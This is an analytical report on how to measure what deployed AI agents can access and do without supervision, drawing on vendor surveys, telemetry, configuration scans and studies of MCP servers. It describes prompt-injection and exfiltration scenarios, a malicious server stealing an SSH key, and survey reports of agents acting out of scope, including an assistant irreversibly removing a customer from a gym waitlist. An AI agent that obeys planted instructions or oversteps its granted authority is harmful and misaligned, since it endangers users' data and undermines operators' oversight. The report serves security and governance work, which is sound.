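# What deployed AI agents can access and do unsupervised: evidence from surveys, telemetry and incidents

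## What are an AI agent's permissions, and how can they be measured?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, querying a database or sending a message. An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. In each round, the model generates a next step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or a person has to step in. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. Companies now also run them in customer service, sales and finance, where the agents read business records and change live systems.

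What an agent can do in a system depends on its permissions, which are rights to read, change or delete things in that system. Companies have given permissions to employees and ordinary software for decades, and agents use the same systems of permissions. But nobody specifies in advance which permissions an agent will use on a given day. The model chooses as it works, based partly on the text it has just processed. An estimate of an agent's authority therefore has to cover both what its permissions allow and who, if anyone, checks before it uses them.

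### From a tool call to a changed record

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes four components of an agent: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment where it all runs. The model alone cannot issue a refund, for example, because it only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it.

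Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up customers and issues refunds. A ticket comes in about a broken kettle. Roughly this happens:

1. The harness passes the ticket to the model, which produces a call to the customer-lookup tool.
2. The tool sends a request to the customer database along with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gets the request through the door.
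3. The database works out which account the credential belongs to and whether that account may read customer records. If it may, the record goes back to the model.
4. The model produces a call to the refund tool, and the payment system runs the same kind of check on the credential that this tool presents.

The payment system doesn't receive the ticket. It checks whether the account may issue refunds, and if so, it sends the money even if there was no broken kettle. Outsiders can exploit this by planting instructions in text that the agent will process, an attack known as prompt injection. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a support ticket containing instructions to collect logs from every data warehouse the agent can access and upload them to an outside address. Whether the attack works depends partly on whether the model follows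 the instructions and partly on whether the agent's credentials give it access to any data warehouses.

The protocol in that title, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a common standard for how agents find and call outside tools. A client inside the AI application (the "host") requests a list of tools from an MCP server. When the model picks one, the client sends the call and the server contacts the system behind it. The shop might connect its agent to one server for tickets and another for payments. MCP standardizes the form of these messages, but it does not enforce access control, as Errico and colleagues point out, and its draft specification makes authorization optional. A list of the MCP servers connected to an agent therefore shows which tools it might be able to use, but the credential each server holds determines what the agent is permitted to do with them.

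### Accounts, keys and tokens

Security teams use the term non-human identity for an account that belongs to software. *Non-Human Identity Security Starts With This Simple Question* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, requires that the entity can prove who it is and that someone can authorize it to access resources. A service account, an account made for software and often shared by several programs, meets both conditions. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests, so it is a credential that an identity uses, not an identity itself. An access token is also a credential, usually with an expiry time and sometimes with a list of the actions it allows.

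If the shop finds its agent's API key in a public code repository and replaces it, the leaked key stops working, but the account behind it keeps every permission it had. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that an API key does not prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it, and that keys tend to give broad access.

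The definition also affects counts of non-human identities. *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025), on the same association's website, includes API keys and apps with delegated access among these identities. A service account with three API keys is one identity under the 2026 definition but could be four under this looser usage. Vendors' figures for how many such identities the average company has may therefore depend on which definition they use.

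### One agent, two accounts

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get its authority. A user can delegate authority to it, or it can have a managed identity of its own.

The quickest way for the shop to get started is to give the agent a senior support employee's login. That account can open every ticket, edit and export every customer record, and issue refunds of any size. It can also change customers' saved payment details, because the employee once covered for a colleague in billing and nobody removed the permission afterwards. An agent using this login has all these permissions, and the logs record its actions under the employee's name.

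Alternatively, the shop creates an account for the agent. That account can read one ticket queue and the records of customers with open tickets, and it can issue refunds of up to $50. A person must approve larger refunds. The access token expires after an hour.

The second set-up comes close to least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs. It also reduces standing access, meaning permissions that stay in force all the time. The employee's login is an example of standing access, since it can change payment details at any hour, even when there are no tickets to handle. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete and, for high-impact actions, credentials issued when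 they are needed.

The narrow account is clearly better, but not everyone uses one, partly for convenience and partly because it is hard to determine which permissions an agent needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft that requests comments, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict at deployment. For example, a future ticket may require a warehouse record that the narrow account cannot read.

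Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a service that stores software projects, using a common older type of token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one project requires only two tools, both read-only, so a token restricted to reading that project would be enough. But if the user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, it needs permission to write code. Companies end up choosing between granting broad access at the start and handling repeated requests for more. The July 2026 revision of MCP clarifies how software should ask for extra permissions partway through a task, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

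Even a correct list of the account's permissions can understate what the agent can do. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company with a support agent much like the shop's adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on its earlier authorization decisions, the attacker can call sensitive account functions, and from there moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. To capture this kind of reach, one would measure what Parkinson and colleagues call an agent's *effective authority*, which is the set of all pairs of operation and resource that it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

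### Granted, used, and possible without approval

Suppose the employee's account has 40 permissions, and over a month the support agent uses three of them: reading tickets, reading customer records and issuing refunds. If there is no approval step, the agent could have used all 40 without asking anyone.

An activity log shows only the three actions the agent used, so an auditor who relied on it would think the agent could do little harm. But a planted instruction or a bad guess by the model could trigger any of the other 37. An auditor who reads only the account settings would overestimate what the agent can do unsupervised if some of the 40 actions need a person's approval. Under the narrow account, the three measures nearly match. The agent has three permissions, uses all three, and can use them without approval, though one needs approval above $50.

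Where the approval step is enforced also matters. In its own apps, Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. Such a setting only governs calls made through the app. If the shop marks refunds as "needs approval" in the agent's software but leaves the employee's full credential in place, the payment system will still accept an unapproved refund from any other program that obtains the credential. A hold inside the payment system would apply to those refunds too.

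### Four parts of unsupervised authority

Unsupervised authority is what an agent's permissions let it do without a person checking first or being in a position to stop it. It has four parts that a company could measure.

**Reach** is the set of systems and data that the agent can get at, including those it can reach only through other software.

**Power** is what the agent can do there. Platforms already rank this to some extent. GitHub's roles run from Read to Admin, and Amazon's cloud service sorts actions into classes from List to Permissions management. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, but they say these numbers only rank the options and do not estimate losses. Reading scores low even when the data is private, so they handle confidentiality separately. These rankings also leave out whether anyone can undo the action, and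 even minor write access can allow changes that the agent cannot reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report of an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

**Checking** covers approval before an action, monitoring with a chance to interrupt during it, and review afterwards. Only the first two can stop an action such as a refund. A yes-or-no record of approval is a crude measure of checking, because people who get too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. NIST calls this consent fatigue.

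**Recall** is who can take the access away, and how fast. In a January 2026 survey of IT and security professionals, funded by the identity-software vendor Aembit, Baron (2026) found that 49% of organisations would disable the agent's identity and 42% would shut down the computing environment it runs in. Only 29% were very confident that they could revoke access rapidly. Confidence is a poor substitute for the actual revocation time, which a company could measure by running a drill. The type of credential also affects how quickly access ends. Services can often validate a signed token without contacting its issuer, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, so a token may keep working after someone disables the account. If tokens expire after an hour, that delay can last at most an hour.

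For the shop's agent, the two set-ups compare like this:

| | Employee's account | Agent's own narrow account |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | All tickets, all customer records, billing details | One ticket queue, records of customers with an open ticket |
| Power | Read, edit, export; refunds of any size | Read; refunds up to $50 |
| Checking | None beforehand; log entries carry the employee's name | A person approves larger refunds; log entries carry the agent's name |
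| Recall | Disabling the account locks out the employee too | A manager disables the account; tokens lapse within an hour |

### What the evidence counts

No single source measures all four parts across many companies. The available evidence comes in four kinds, and each counts something different.

Surveys count people who answer on behalf of their organisations, and Baron had 228 responses. Surveys can cover things that leave no technical trace, such as who is responsible for an agent, but each response depends on what one employee knows.

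In a configuration scan, software reads a company's settings and lists the permissions that each agent, connection or account has. Interpreting the results requires knowing which unit was counted. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows held more permissions than they needed, and a vendor's finding that identities in its cloud data used 1% of the permissions they held. Neither figure is specific to agents, because the workflows are automated scripts and the identities include people and ordinary software. A scan can also miss an approval step that exists outside the settings it reads.

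Usage telemetry, the data that software records as it runs, counts tool calls or sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. It reports that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, since Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic cannot link customers' separate calls into sessions, though it can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, Claude Code. An agent that makes hundreds of calls per task also counts for more in the customer sample than one that makes three.

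Incident catalogues count cases like the one at the gym. They show in some detail what can go wrong, but they include only cases that someone noticed and reported.

These units can give very different results for the same agents. In a hypothetical example, ten companies use agents. Nine of them run one agent each, with a person approving its actions, and each agent makes 100 tool calls a day. The tenth runs 91 agents without approval, and each makes 1,000 calls a day. A survey would correctly show that approval is required at 90% of organisations, a scan that it is required for 9% of agents, and telemetry that it is required for about 1% of tool calls.

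The same caution applies to real figures. Baron's finding that 53% of organisations use human approval or review steps for agents' high-impact actions can neither confirm nor contradict Anthropic's 73%, because the two figures measure different things. An organisation counts towards the 53% if it has such a step anywhere, even if most of its agents never reach it. The 73% covers calls of all kinds, most of them low-risk, and includes people who were steering the work without approving each action. Incident counts are even harder to interpret because they have no denominator. Fifty reported bad refunds, for example, could come from a thousand agents or a million.

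## Who produces the figures, and how far can they be trusted?

Most figures on agents come from firms that sell ways to control them. Typically, a security vendor pays for a survey of IT and security staff, then publishes the results with a description of its product. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which ran Baron's survey for Aembit, ran three more between September 2025 and January 2026. Strata, which sells software for managing identities across different clouds, paid for the CSA's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which drew 285 responses. Zenity, whose platform secures and governs agents, paid for the survey behind the CSA's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Token Security, whose product finds a company's agents and limits their access, paid for another, which the CSA (2026) published in the same month.

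Other vendors hire research firms or publish under their own name. SailPoint (2025), an identity-security company, used Dimensional Research. Cequence, which protects applications and agents, used Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) for the report *Agents Without Guardrails*, summarised in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey by the security firm Illumio. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they call, commissioned a survey of technology executives. The security company Sophos had by far the largest sample, but according to the trade magazine Security Management, its survey covered identity breaches of every kind, including those that start with a person's login.

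The SANS Institute, a training and research organisation, also takes money from sponsors, but Greene (2026) says in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that they had no role in the survey's design, data collection or analysis. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that the survey had over 500 participants.

Two of the main sources count agents or their actions directly. One is the start-up Arrakis Security's examination of agents in its customers' live systems, reported in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The other is Anthropic's tool-call data.

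| Source | Date | Who paid | Sample | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | Published May 2025 | SailPoint | 353 IT professionals with security duties | Organisations |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Survey September–October 2025 | Strata | 285 IT and security professionals | Organisations |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Survey September and November 2025 | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Organisations |
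| Baron | Survey January 2026 | Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | Organisations |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Survey January 2026 | Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Organisations |
| Greene, for SANS | Published March 2026 | Several sponsors | Over 500 security professionals | Organisations |
| Gravitee | Published 2026 | Gravitee | 750 technology chiefs and vice-presidents | Organisations, plus an estimate of agents |
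| Security Management, on Sophos | Published May 2026 | Sophos | 5,000 IT and security leaders | Organisations |
| Mascellino, on EMA | Published August 2026 | Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at firms with 1,000 or more staff | Organisations |
| Zorz, on Illumio | Published October 2026 | Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Organisations |
| Pogorelec, on Arrakis | Published October 2026 | Arrakis | Thousands of customers' agents over 12 weeks | Agents |
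| Anthropic | Published 2026 | Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents | Tool calls |

### Sponsors who sell the remedy

In all four CSA surveys, the sponsor and CSA's analysts wrote the questionnaire together, and the analysts then analysed the answers. The sponsor could influence the results without falsifying anything, because it helped choose the subjects and word the questions.

Baron asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements. Of those who answered, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need, and 79% that agents open access routes that are hard to monitor. But 64% also agreed that their policies explicitly separate agents from human users, and 69% that they can trace an agent's actions back to whatever started them. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire puts forward, may be one reason the alarming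 and reassuring statements got fairly similar support. All four statements could still be true of the same company. But if acquiescence is raising the percentages, a sponsor can get high agreement with an alarming statement just by including it in the survey.

The sponsor's interest can also affect which number becomes the headline. According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, but this figure counts everyone who did not pick the top answer, "very clearly". In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions, and 8% said agents never do. Zenity's chief executive called violations routine for "9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone except the 8%.

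SANS keeps sponsors away from its questionnaire, which removes part of this problem. But SANS sells security training, so it too benefits when companies worry about security.

### Who answers, and the margin of error

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from asking some organisations instead of all of them. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n),

where n is the number of responses. For Baron's 228 responses this gives ±6.5 percentage points, and for Illumio's 1,100 it gives ±3. EMA's 202 responses give ±7. In a sample that small, each person is worth half a point, so the decimal in a figure like 35.6% (72 people) means very little.

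These margins apply to a random sample, in which every organisation has a known chance of selection. The surveys' samples depend instead on who is invited and who replies. SailPoint invited IT professionals and counted the 353 who qualified and completed the survey. The least selective is *AI Agent Security & Identity*, a SurveyMonkey questionnaire that anyone with the link can fill in.

People whose company has just had trouble with an agent are probably more willing to answer a survey about agent security. Suppose 40% of all companies have had such trouble, and their staff are twice as likely to respond. The survey would then get 80 responses from companies with trouble for every 60 from the rest, so the survey result would be 80/140, or 57%. A larger sample wouldn't correct this bias. With 1,100 responses, the margin of error would run from 54% to 60%, which looks precise but excludes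 the true figure of 40%.

Some surveys also restrict who can take part. EMA surveyed large firms that were "deploying or evaluating" agents. All 804 executives in an Economist Enterprise study for Rubrik, a company that sells monitoring for agents, already had agents running, and their organisations had revenue of at least $500 million. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026), 85% of respondents were in the United States, and the largest group worked at organisations with 100 to 1,000 employees. A headline about "enterprises" from a restricted survey may describe only large companies that were already interested in agents, though the restriction is reasonable because companies without agents have little to report about them.

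### What respondents know about their agents

In Baron's survey, a third of respondents admitted they were unsure how often their agents' credentials change. Readers can allow for that uncertainty, but confident answers are harder to interpret.

In the Token Security survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least half reported both (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). A company might be confident because it has just searched its systems and found the unknown agents, but many of those respondents would have given an incomplete inventory if surveyed before the search. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* describes a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 leaders in which 23% claimed full visibility into their agents, a figure Rubrik says is probably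 an overestimate.

Respondents who don't know what their agents have done can make a figure too low as well as too high. When EMA asked whether an agent had ever acted outside its intended scope, just over a third of respondents reported no *known* case and 1% were unsure, according to TechInformed. Yet just over 46% of the same sample could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days. Some of the companies with no known case may have had no way to notice one.

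Answers also vary with the respondent's job. When Darktrace, another security vendor, asked how independently AI acts in security operations, 18% of executives said it had high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. Okta, an identity company, surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers for *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), which allows the same kind of comparison. Most of the other surveys questioned mainly IT and security staff, who may never see an agent that the sales department set up.

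### What counts as an agent

SailPoint defines agents as autonomous systems that "perceive, make decisions, and take action" to achieve specific goals, which could arguably include a spam filter that moves messages into a folder. The SurveyMonkey questionnaire uses a broader definition that covers any "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes", which would include a nightly backup script. Greene reports a single figure for organisations that use "agentic AI or automations" needing credentials, so readers can't tell how many of them have agents.

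Respondents bring their own definitions as well. In Baron's survey, 63% agreed that different teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently.

Such differences probably explain part of the disagreement over how common agents are. SailPoint reported in May 2025 that 82% of organisations used them. In September and October 2025, the CSA survey for Strata found agents in production at 40% of organisations. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026) gives 24% for the last quarter of 2025, with another 50% running pilots. These figures cannot form a trend, because the three samples differ and "using" agents is a looser criterion than having them in production. The same applies to any rate of incidents or controls that takes "organisations with agents" as its base.

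### What counts as an incident

Gravitee's best-known figure, 88%, is the share of firms that had "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident related to an AI agent within a year, according to the company's announcement. A firm that suspected a leak but never confirmed it counts the same as one that found a deleted database. The announcement's examples of what went wrong also include agents acting on outdated or incomplete information, which many security teams would call an error rather than a breach.

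A later Gravitee press release, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026), drops the qualification and opens with over 80% of firms across major industries "reporting AI-related security breaches and data leaks". Gravitee similarly reworded its other headline finding, that 47% of agents were not actively monitored or secured, by calling these agents "ungoverned" and "at risk of going rogue". It then applied the 47% to an estimated 3 million agents at large American and British firms and reported that more than 1.5 million were at risk, although 47% of 3 million is about 1.4 million.

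NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), which has nearly the same title as Gravitee's report, says that 1 in 5 organisations had at least one agent-related breach. The samples differ, so wording cannot explain the whole gap between 20% and 88%. But "suspected incident" is a much wider category than "breach", so anyone quoting either number should keep its wording. Illumio's survey uses a similarly broad category. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports the share of organisations with at least one AI-related "security issue or warning sign", and the research covered attackers' use of AI as well as companies' own systems.

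### From organisations to agents

Even with a perfectly worded question and a random sample, organisations with more agents would have more chances to be counted as affected, because a survey counts an organisation if any one of its agents caused trouble.

Suppose each agent has a 2% chance per year of taking at least one out-of-scope action, meaning an action beyond what its operator intended or allowed. The chance that one agent gets through the year without doing so is 98%. If the agents are independent, the chance that all N of them do is 0.98 multiplied by itself N times. In general, with a yearly chance p for each agent, the share of organisations affected is

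1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each agent has a 2% chance of causing an incident, 18% of organisations will have at least one incident if each runs 10 agents, 64% if each runs 50, and 98% if each runs 200. If companies expand from 50 agents to 200 between one annual survey and the next, the headline figure will rise from 64% to 98% even though the agents are no less reliable.

The share of organisations affected reveals little about the risk per agent unless we also know how many agents each organisation runs. Suppose a survey finds that 65% of organisations were affected in a year. The yearly chance per agent is about 19% if each organisation runs five agents, 2% if each runs 50, and 0.2% if each runs 500, which is a 90-fold range. Knowing the average number of agents isn't enough either. With a 2% yearly chance per agent, the formula gives 58% overall if half the organisations run 10 agents and half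 run 200, but 88% if every organisation runs the average of 105.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Agents in one company often share a model, a service account or a badly written instruction, so they tend to fail together. If either all of a company's agents failed or none did, a 2% chance of failure per agent would affect only 2% of organisations, however many agents each ran. Real companies presumably fall between this extreme and full independence. A given survey result therefore implies a higher failure rate per agent than the simple formula suggests, but how much higher depends on how strongly the failures are correlated.

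An insurer that wants to know how many clients may file a claim should still use the organisation-level figure, but it is the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to trust a particular agent.

### What telemetry leaves out

Configuration scans and usage data avoid the problems of memory and guesswork, but they cover only the systems that one company can see. Arrakis examined thousands of agents, all at its own customers. Those customers may have bought monitoring because they had lost track of their agents, or because they take more care than most, so the direction of the bias is unclear. CTech's *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed* describes Arrakis as a start-up at its first main funding stage. If it has only a few customers, one large company with unusual habits could supply much of the sample. Data from larger vendors has the same limit. *2026 State of AI Security*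 (Woo, 2026) describes Orca Security's data, which covers more than 1,200 organisations, all on Orca's own platform.

A scan's results also depend on its definitions. Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, so an agent that prepares quarterly accounts could look abandoned after 60 days. Arrakis also counted sensitive connections with no *verified* protection against data leaks, but such protection, like an approval step, may exist outside the settings a scan reads.

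Two accounts of the same data can use the same number to measure different things. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) draws on 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, and reports that people used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. In Cyera's account of the research, 4% is a share of workers. Cyera says that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers take any action, and that those workers use 17% of the permissions available to them. If every worker held the same permissions, people would be using about 0.7% of the permissions in such an application. Both figures can be correct if most of the use is in a few busy applications. Neither figure covers agents, though both companies say agents will inherit the unused access.

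A model provider's data has different gaps. Anthropic sees the calls that its own models make, but none from agents that run on a competitor's model. It also can't see everything that happens after a call. If a company's payment system holds a refund until a manager approves it, the approval may not appear in Anthropic's data. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits if they appear well supervised, while security vendors benefit if agents appear poorly supervised.

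### Where the sources agree

Despite these objections, the sources often point in the same direction, even when their figures differ. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes. In EMA's, nearly all respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents were not over-privileged, but only a third limited agents to the access they need. These comparisons are more reliable than either figure alone, because the same people answered both questions and an unusually worried sample would affect both answers. But part of the gap comes from the questions themselves, since a broad, easy question nearly always gets more yeses than a narrow, demanding one.

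Agreement among vendor surveys is weaker evidence than it appears, since the sponsors have similar interests and question similar people. Agreement counts for more when the methods have different flaws. Greene's SANS survey, with no sponsor involved in the questions, found that only 8% of organisations replace more than three-quarters of their software credentials every 90 days. Arrakis read agents' configuration settings and found that 19% of agents used keys and tokens that never expire. Nervous respondents could distort the survey result, and Arrakis's customers may be unrepresentative, but neither problem affects the other figure. Together the two findings make it likely that long-lived credentials are common in companies that use agents. Estimating how common they are among agents in general would require a random sample of agents from many companies.

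## Which systems and data can deployed agents reach?

Companies tend to give their agents access to several kinds of system. In January 2026, Baron asked which environments an organisation's agents interact with. The most common answer was internal applications or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other), at 56%. Next were online business software at 49%, cloud infrastructure at 44%, data platforms at 37%, software build pipelines at 35%, and laptops and other devices at 34%.

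These shares add up to 255%, which means many respondents selected more than one environment. Another 15% reported no agents in production. If the remaining 85% all selected at least one environment, they selected three on average.

The figures measure how widely agents have spread, not how much they can do, because one agent is enough to put an organisation in any of these groups and "interact with" covers both reading and writing.

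### No agents, or none in production?

In the same survey, 18% of organisations said they used no agents, but only 15% reported having none in production. These figures are inconsistent, because an organisation that uses no agents has none in production either.

The gap is only about seven people out of 228, so a few inconsistent answers could explain it. Alternatively, only people with agents may have answered the question about environments. The 15% would then be a share of the other 82%, and about 30% of all organisations would have no agents in production (18 + 0.15 × 82). The 56% for internal applications would fall to 46% of all organisations.

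Baron reads the 15% who ticked "not in production" as a sign that most deployments have moved beyond isolated tests, but that may be too generous. Leaving the option unticked doesn't confirm that a company's agents are in production, and the CSA survey for Strata had found production agents at only 40% of organisations a few months earlier.

The types of agent respondents reported roughly match the list of environments. Task automation was the most common at 67%, and 41% had agents for infrastructure or IT operations, close to the 44% with agents in cloud infrastructure. Half had coding agents, but only 35% had agents in build pipelines, the automated systems that test and release software. Many coding assistants presumably work on a developer's machine and leave the release to the existing process.

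### Kinds of data

Knowing that an agent can enter a data platform doesn't tell us which data it can read there. A May 2025 announcement from SailPoint lists customer information, financial data, intellectual property, legal documents and supply-chain transactions among the data that agents could access. It gives no percentage for any of these types, and it doesn't distinguish between agents that can open one contract and agents that can open every contract.

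SailPoint found that agents had accessed unauthorised systems or resources at 39% of companies and had downloaded sensitive content at 32%. The agents with unauthorised access could evidently get into systems that nobody had meant to open to them, and a list of intended connections would have missed those systems. SailPoint also found that 60% of respondents saw agents' access to privileged data as a source of risk, but people can worry about access that their own agents don't have.

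### What a scan of live agents found

Arrakis examined agents in its customers' live systems and found that 70% were connected to at least one outside service it classes as sensitive, according to Pogorelec. Of those agents, 99.4% had no verified data loss prevention on the sensitive connection. Data loss prevention is software that inspects outgoing data and can block, say, a file of card numbers. So only about 4 in every 1,000 agents had a sensitive connection with verified protection.

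The 70% figure depends heavily on what counts as sensitive, and Arrakis includes cloud storage, AI services and marketing platforms. Cloud storage might hold payroll files or just images for a public website. A marketing platform usually holds customers' names and email addresses, but an agent that only schedules posts may never access them.

AI services are the oddest item on the list, because every agent needs a model and many companies rent one from an outside provider. If the scan counts that link, even an agent that only summarises public news has a sensitive connection. Counting it is reasonable, since whatever the agent sends to the model leaves the company, but a company that has already vetted its model provider would learn little from the result. Separate figures for customer records, financial data and source code would be much more useful than a single figure for everything sensitive.

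The 99.4% figure is so close to 100% that it barely separates careful companies from careless ones. It may partly reflect that companies have traditionally put this kind of protection on email and employees' laptops, and an agent moving data between two cloud services may pass through neither.

The scan could understate reach because some agents had connections to services outside their listed integrations, and others could pass a task to a second agent that runs under its own credentials. For example, the online shop's support agent might be unable to open supplier contracts but able to ask a purchasing agent to summarise one. It would get the summary without any change to its permissions, and a scan of its own connections would miss this indirect access to contracts.

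The 70% figure measures the access agents hold. They may use far less, because about three-quarters of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days.

Scans can also miss whole products. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reports nearly 1,000 third-party products with embedded AI outside single sign-on, the central login through which a company controls access to its software. Identity systems don't detect these products by default, so an inventory that starts from the central login would miss any agents inside them. But a product with embedded AI doesn't necessarily contain an agent, and estimating how many such products a typical company has requires knowing how many companies' systems the count covered.

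### What the available tools can do

Many MCP servers are public, so researchers can study the tools on offer without access to any company's systems. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, took the 300 most popular servers from a directory of about 6,000 and managed to download 296. An AI model read each server's code and documentation and listed the capabilities that the server requires:

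| Capability | Share of 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Outgoing network access | 83.1% |
| Reading environment variables, where programs often keep API keys | 79.6% |
| Reading files | 74.1% |
| Writing files | 49.3% |

A small minority needed to run commands on the computer. At least 57% (83.1 + 74.1 − 100) needed both network access and file reading, which together are enough to copy a file off the computer.

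The model's lists seem fairly reliable. Two researchers wrote their own lists for 48 of the servers, and these matched the model's on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the mismatches were capabilities the model had missed, so the true shares may be slightly higher.

A server can still reach much more than it needs. Many MCP servers run on the user's computer with all the user's privileges, so a server that only has to look up the weather can also open the user's documents. Bühler and colleagues tested this with a malicious server that tried to steal an SSH private key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. When the researchers blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it. In a full sandbox, an isolated environment that hid the file, it couldn't read the key.

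*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covered far more tools in less detail. The study collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. An AI model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that reason about it, and tools that act, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
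|---|---|---|
| Read | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reason | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Act | 36.0% | 64.8% |

About a third of the tools can change something, but their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. These tools are not limited to a fixed set of systems, so an agent controlling a browser where an employee is logged in can potentially reach every site and business application open to that employee.

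Stein found 47 servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. These counts do not show that anyone has deployed the tools, because anyone can publish such a server and it may never handle real money.

Downloads are better but still indirect evidence of use, because a download records an installation, not a tool call. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and counts each installation once for every tool on the server. If a browser server has two tools that read pages and eight that click or type, a thousand installations would add 2,000 to the reading total and 8,000 to the acting total, even if every agent only read pages. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

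Public collections leave out the tools that companies build privately for their own systems, and these tools may give access to much more sensitive data. Stein therefore treats the public tools as a lower bound on what agents can do.

### Tools open to anyone on the internet

If an MCP server is on the internet and doesn't require a credential, anyone who finds it can use the server's own access to the system behind it.

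Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for remote MCP servers using search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates and sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% required a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password.

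Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data, so the 40% is a poor estimate of the share of servers that leak real data. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

Servers with authentication also had security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. Eighty-one of them connected to other services on the user's behalf, so a flaw in the server could expose the user's account elsewhere. But the 119 were probably weaker than average, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers whose strict enterprise access controls blocked the tests.

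In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) drew candidate servers from eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed that 640 were live and ran security tests on 414 of those. Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Servers that require an API key also lack OAuth but aren't open to everyone, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, not 40.55%. Padilla's sample also leans towards weakly protected servers because it excludes those that rejected every probe.

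Of four scans, Padilla counted servers that required no credential in only one, and found 106 out of 464 (23%). The difference between 23% and 40.55% could come from the sources of candidates, the date or the method of checking.

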